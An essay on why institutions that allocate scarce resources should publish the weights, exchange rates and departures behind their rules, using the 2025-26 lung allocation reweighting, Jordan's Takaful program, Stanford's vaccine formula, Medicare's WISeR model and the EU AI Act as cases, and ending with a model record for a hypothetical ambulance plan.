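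The usual standard in health care comes from Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, who studied how American insurers decided which treatments to cover. Their book *Setting Limits Fairly* (2002) starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about principles, such as how much priority the sickest patients should get. Daniels and Sabin ask what process would give the losing side a reason to accept the result. Their answer, which they call accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions. The institution must publish its decisions and the reasons for them. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting varied needs with limited resources. People must be able to challenge a decision, and the institution must be able to revise it. Someone must enforce the other three.

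The philosopher Alex Friedman argued in 2008 that an institution could meet all four conditions and still give the people it turned down no good reason to go along with the decision. Gibson, Martin and Singer, who studied priority setting in Canadian hospitals, found in 2005 that powerful participants could dominate a process that looked fair on paper. They proposed a fifth condition, that the institution reduce differences in power among participants.

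The conditions have another gap when applied to allocation rules. They require reasons, but "we balanced urgency against efficiency" is consistent with almost any exchange rate between the two, so a patient who wants to challenge the balance also needs to know the rate.

### How the lung weights changed

Staff at an organ procurement organization are supposed to offer a donor's lungs to candidates in the order of their composite allocation scores. Sometimes they skip down the list, a practice known as allocation out of sequence. Halpern, Singh and colleagues note in *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant* (2025) that skipping may help place medically complex organs but may also worsen inequities. About 15 percent of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024, according to an official of HRSA, the agency that oversees the transplant network.

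In October 2025, HRSA reported that out-of-sequence allocation had grown since the score took effect in 2023. The lung committee was then preparing a plan to improve access for patients with type O blood. The network's board told the committee to address out-of-sequence allocation first because, as OPTN explains, staff who bypassed the list could defeat any change made for them.

The score was reweighted on the theory that it had made the list too slow to work through. OPTN reports that the first 25 places on a typical list used to include candidates from about 8 transplant programs but had come to include candidates from about 15. A program has an hour to answer the first offer and half an hour for each further candidate, so getting through 20 places can take around 11 hours. Giving distance more weight would put candidates from fewer programs near the top.

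The evidence for this theory was mixed. Staff mostly skipped candidates early in the list, before they would have had many programs to call. The time between the first and last electronic notifications had fallen after the new score was introduced, and a few procurement organizations accounted for most of the cases. A HRSA official suggested that staff who face a long list of programs may go straight to one that is likely to accept, which would explain the early skipping.

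The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT, 2026) points out that out-of-sequence allocation also rose for livers and kidneys, which had no composite score, after those organs began to be shared over wider areas. The society presents this as a reason not to blame the lung score. But if wider sharing is the cause, keeping lungs closer to the donor is a plausible remedy.

The committee had little time to find out. It asked for simulations of three new distance scales at several weights. These could predict travel and deaths, but not whether staff would follow the list, which was the main purpose of the change. According to OPTN, the modelers had no way to represent that behavior. One member suggested enforcing the existing policy instead.

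The board eventually chose an option that combined a 15 percent weight with a steeper distance scale. In the simulation, it shortened the median trip by about 100 nautical miles and cut the number of programs in the first 25 places from 16 to 14. That would undo roughly a quarter of the increase since 2023. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, within the margin of error, and children and short candidates got slightly fewer transplants. A representative of SRTR, the transplant registry, warned that short candidates, who are more often women, already had the worst access.

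On November 17, all 12 members who voted chose to leave the score unchanged and keep monitoring. The vice chair then asked which option they would pick if the board insisted on a change. According to OPTN, nine chose the 15 percent option and three abstained. Three days later, the board adopted that option as an emergency action by 30 votes to 2.

The committee's chair told the board that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had by then fallen close to its level before the score (OPTN, 2025). Board members questioned whether the improvement would last once people felt less closely watched. HRSA had also told the committee that the violations exposed the network to lawsuits, which took money away from patients.

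### What five points did

The other goals' combined share of the points fell from 90 percent to 85. OPTN multiplied each of their weights by 85/90, which reduced 25 to 23.61 and 20 to 18.89 and kept the ratios between them the same. But the ratio of the weight on distance to the weight on waiting-list survival rose from 10/25 to 15/23.61, an increase of 59 percent.

The new distance scale mattered even more for some patients. Suppose one candidate is 400 nautical miles from the donor and can expect to live 300 of the next 365 days without a transplant. Another is 1,000 miles away, and the two are equal in every other way. The old and new formulas imply these break-even points:

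| Version of the score | Points lost between 400 and 1,000 miles | The distant candidate ranks first with fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% weight, old scale | 1.25 | 241 days to live |
| 15% weight, old scale (never adopted) | 1.88 | 217 days to live |
| 15% weight, new scale | 9.00 | 94 days to live |

Raising the weight alone would have moved the threshold by 24 days. Changing the scale as well moved it by 147.

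### Comment after the fact

Public comment ran from May 20 to July 3, 2026 (OPTN, 2026), after the rule for allocating lungs had taken effect on May 7.

In February, the Lung Transplant Foundation, which published *Understanding Recent Lung Allocation Policy Updates*, had already written to HRSA and OPTN with the backing of seventeen other groups. The letter asked when the change would start, when the public could comment and why the board had overridden the committee. The foundation later said that it had received an acknowledgment but no answer. By the last days of the comment period, nearly 350 people had submitted comments through its website, which supplied a template. The number of comments shows that opposition was widespread, but they add few separate arguments.

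The most detailed objection came from directors of lung transplant programs in California and Washington, including Erika Lease, who chaired the committee while it was designing the original score. Their letter, which OPTN published with the other comments, cites a 2026 analysis by Valapour and colleagues in the journal *Chest*. In that analysis, West Coast programs had about 30 percent fewer donors available than Midwestern ones even before the change, after adjustment. The new parameters reduced availability in every region and more than doubled the gap between the best- and worst-placed programs. Reweighting doesn't change how many people donate lungs, so the gap is more informative than the general decline.

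Neeraj Sinha, who works at a member institution but wrote in a personal capacity, first criticized the change and later came to support it in part. Sinha now argues that a score that rewards extreme urgency encourages hospitals to list patients who are already desperately ill and keep them waiting in that state. Giving distance more weight might weaken that incentive. Deaths on the waiting list could then rise for a while even as patients lived longer from the start of their illness. Sinha concedes that the standard measures don't capture survival from that point, so routine monitoring is unlikely to confirm the effect.

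The monitoring plan sensibly separates out the period from August 5, 2025, to May 6, 2026, when people were already paying more attention to out-of-sequence allocation. A simple comparison with 2024 would have made an improvement that came before the new weights look like their effect. But the public still can't easily check the result. In June 2026 a board member asked for a dashboard showing out-of-sequence allocation by organ, and HRSA replied that it was still working on one, according to OPTN (2026). At the same meeting, staff found that a web page error had hidden new public comments.

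The board's resolution says the change expires 12 months after its effective date unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it following public comment. If the 12 months run from May 7, 2026, the 15 percent weight lapses on May 7, 2027. But the resolution also made the change effective "upon notice" to members, and OPTN (2026) counted the six-month deadline for opening public comment from the board's approval in November 2025. If the 12 months also ran from then, the change would have lapsed in November 2026. A calendar expiration date in the resolution would have prevented the confusion.

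The board's agenda for August 20, seven weeks after comments closed, listed no vote on the lung weights. It did list a separate policy on out-of-sequence offers, which the board was preparing to release for public comment in September (OPTN, 2026).

### A visible weight and a bypassed list

Critics could make such precise objections because the weights and scales were public. Valapour and colleagues could use the new parameters in their own analysis, and anyone can reproduce the break-even points above. Under the old categories, researchers had to use past lists to estimate how much a mile was worth.

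Visibility gave them less influence than they wanted. By Daniels and Sabin's standard, the board did well at publishing its decision and setting an expiry date, but worse at explaining why it overrode its own experts. People could object only after the rule was in force. Enforcement was also weak, because HRSA, which oversees the network, had itself pressed for the change. It is also unclear who made the decision, since the board voted but its executive committee later described the vote as a response to a HRSA directive.

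The published weights also hadn't stopped staff from bypassing the list. When they did, someone at a procurement organization decided who got the lungs, overriding the formula's tradeoff between distance and urgency. That person may have had a good reason. If a hospital turns down lungs just before surgery, for example, there may be no time to work through the remaining names. The committee had asked OPTN to define these urgent cases and count them separately from violations.

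An institution that publishes a rule should therefore also publish how often staff depart from it, why, and who gains and loses when they do. Otherwise an outsider who audits the formula perfectly can still be wrong about who gets the resource.

If staff often depart from a rule, the institution can enforce it, make it easier to follow or change its weights. In November 2025, the case for the first two options was stronger. Violations were falling without a new score, and the board had approved tools to screen out unsuitable offers sooner, but they had not yet been implemented. Changing the weights disadvantaged distant patients for an improvement in compliance that nobody could estimate. OPTN said the change would "not completely alleviate" the problem. The best argument for the board is that it made the experiment temporary, but that helps only if someone can tell by the deadline whether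 it worked.

### Weights that nobody disclosed or owned

Jordan's Takaful program, which pays cash to poor families with World Bank support, shows how much harder it is to object when the weights are secret. According to Human Rights Watch's 2023 report *Automated Neglect*, the program's software ranks applicants by 57 indicators, including electricity and water use, and the government did not disclose the weights. A poor family with an old, inefficient heater may use more electricity than a richer one, and so look less poor.

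The World Bank defends this kind of targeting as a way to do the most for the poorest people on a limited budget, whereas Human Rights Watch favors universal benefits. Publishing the weights wouldn't settle that disagreement, which is about the goal, but it would let a rejected family find out whether it was turned down because of its heater. Without the weights, the family can correct a wrong answer on its form but can't argue that the question counts for too much.

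In December 2020, Stanford Medicine had about 5,000 first doses of a COVID-19 vaccine for its staff. The first group to receive them included only seven of its more than 1,300 residents and fellows, the doctors in training who treated many of the COVID-19 patients. When these doctors protested, managers blamed a complex algorithm that they said had gone wrong.

*MIT Technology Review* then published the formula, a short list of points that a person could add up by hand. Scores rose with age, and the oldest and youngest staff got a bonus that most residents didn't qualify for. Other points depended on infection rates in a person's job and department, but residents rotate between departments, and the formula didn't count contact with COVID-19 patients. People had chosen each of these rules. The hospital could have found the problem in minutes by counting the residents in the first group to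 be vaccinated before announcing it, and a named owner would have had a reason to check. Stanford apologized and revised the plan.

### When a contractor earns more by refusing

A weight can also be in a contract, where nobody will find it by examining the software. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model is a six-year trial that began in six states in January 2026. It is part of Medicare, the American insurance program mainly for people over 65. In the trial, technology companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments, such as implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery, meet Medicare's rules before Medicare pays for them.

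Under the terms that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) announced in 2025, each company receives a share of the spending that its reviews prevent. If the share were 10 percent, a company could earn $3,000 by refusing a $30,000 implant and nothing by approving it. In a borderline case, where either answer might be medically defensible, the company would therefore have a financial reason to refuse.

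As safeguards, CMS requires a licensed clinician to make any decision that a treatment doesn't qualify, lets doctors resubmit requests and appeal, and adjusts the company's payments based on measures of quality. These safeguards make flagrant refusals less likely, but the company still has a financial interest in refusing close cases. A better contract might pay the same fee for every review and deduct money for each refusal overturned on appeal. At a minimum, a record of the tradeoff should state how everyone who applies the rule is paid.

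### What the law makes institutions write down

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a written objective. Annex IV lists what the provider of a high-risk system must document, including "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of its parameters. High-risk uses include deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits, dispatching emergency services and triaging emergency patients.

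These duties were due to apply to such uses in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in *The National Law Review*, reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

Annex IV also mentions tradeoffs, but only those a provider makes in choosing technical solutions to meet the Act's requirements, such as accuracy and security. It doesn't require providers to state how many averted deaths in one place the system would give up for one in another. The documentation is for regulators, so an applicant has no general right to read it. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but that isn't the same as a statement of the weights.

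The Act may not cover a points score at all, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. The lung score and Stanford's formula would probably both fall outside the definition if a European agency used them. An agency could therefore avoid the duty to document its objective by using a simpler rule, even when lives depend on the result.

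Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers simpler tools too, and its records are public. Central government departments must complete a record for any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, with some exemptions. The template has fields for who is responsible, why the department uses the tool, what part people play in the decision and how someone can appeal. These cover several of the conditions for accountability. But the standard is government policy, not statute, and it doesn't specifically call for exchange rates, the results of the options the department rejected, or the date the choice expires.

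American federal rules require organ allocation policies to include ways of checking compliance, and require OPTN to review the policies periodically. Neither European document puts as much emphasis on whether staff follow the rule.

### A model record of a tradeoff

An agency can record its choice without waiting for a law to require it. The record below is for the hypothetical county that chose among four ambulance plans, and assumes it picked plan Q. The record would fit on two pages, and someone who disagrees with the choice could use it to show exactly where they think the county went wrong.

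| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and decider | The county board adopted plan Q on March 2, 2027, by 5 votes to 2. The director of emergency services carries it out and answers questions about it. |
| Goals | Avert as many deaths as possible each year in town and in the countryside, counted separately. |
| Options | P averts 10 deaths in town and 0 in the countryside. Q averts 4 and 4. R averts 0 and 10. The board dropped S (3 and 3) because Q is better in both places. |
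| Exchange rate | Compared with P, the county gives up six averted deaths in town for four in the countryside, or 1.5 to one. The board would accept up to two to one. |
| Who loses | Q averts two fewer deaths a year in total than P or R. Compared with P, the loss falls on people in town. |
| Reasons | Every resident pays for the service, and the board will not adopt a plan that averts no deaths in one half of the county. |
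| Dissent | Two members preferred P. They objected to giving up two lives a year for a more even split. |
| Uncertainty | The four deaths averted in the countryside could be as few as two or as many as six. The estimate assumes that the county can staff both rural stations. |
| Money | The ambulance contractor receives a fixed fee that does not depend on where it sends vehicles. |
| Departures | Dispatchers may depart from the plan in an emergency and must log the reason the same day. The county publishes the number of departures each month, by reason and area. |
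| Appeals | Any resident can ask the state ombudsman, who does not report to the board, to review the plan. The board must reply in public within 60 days and can change the plan. |
| Monitoring | The county publishes response times monthly for each area. Deaths are too few to judge after one year, so analysts update the estimates after two. |
| What would reopen the decision | An updated estimate of fewer than three deaths averted in the countryside, which would push the exchange rate above two to one, or departures on more than 5 percent of calls. |
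| Expiry | June 30, 2029. The plan lapses on that date, and the previous plan returns, unless the board votes again after public comment. |
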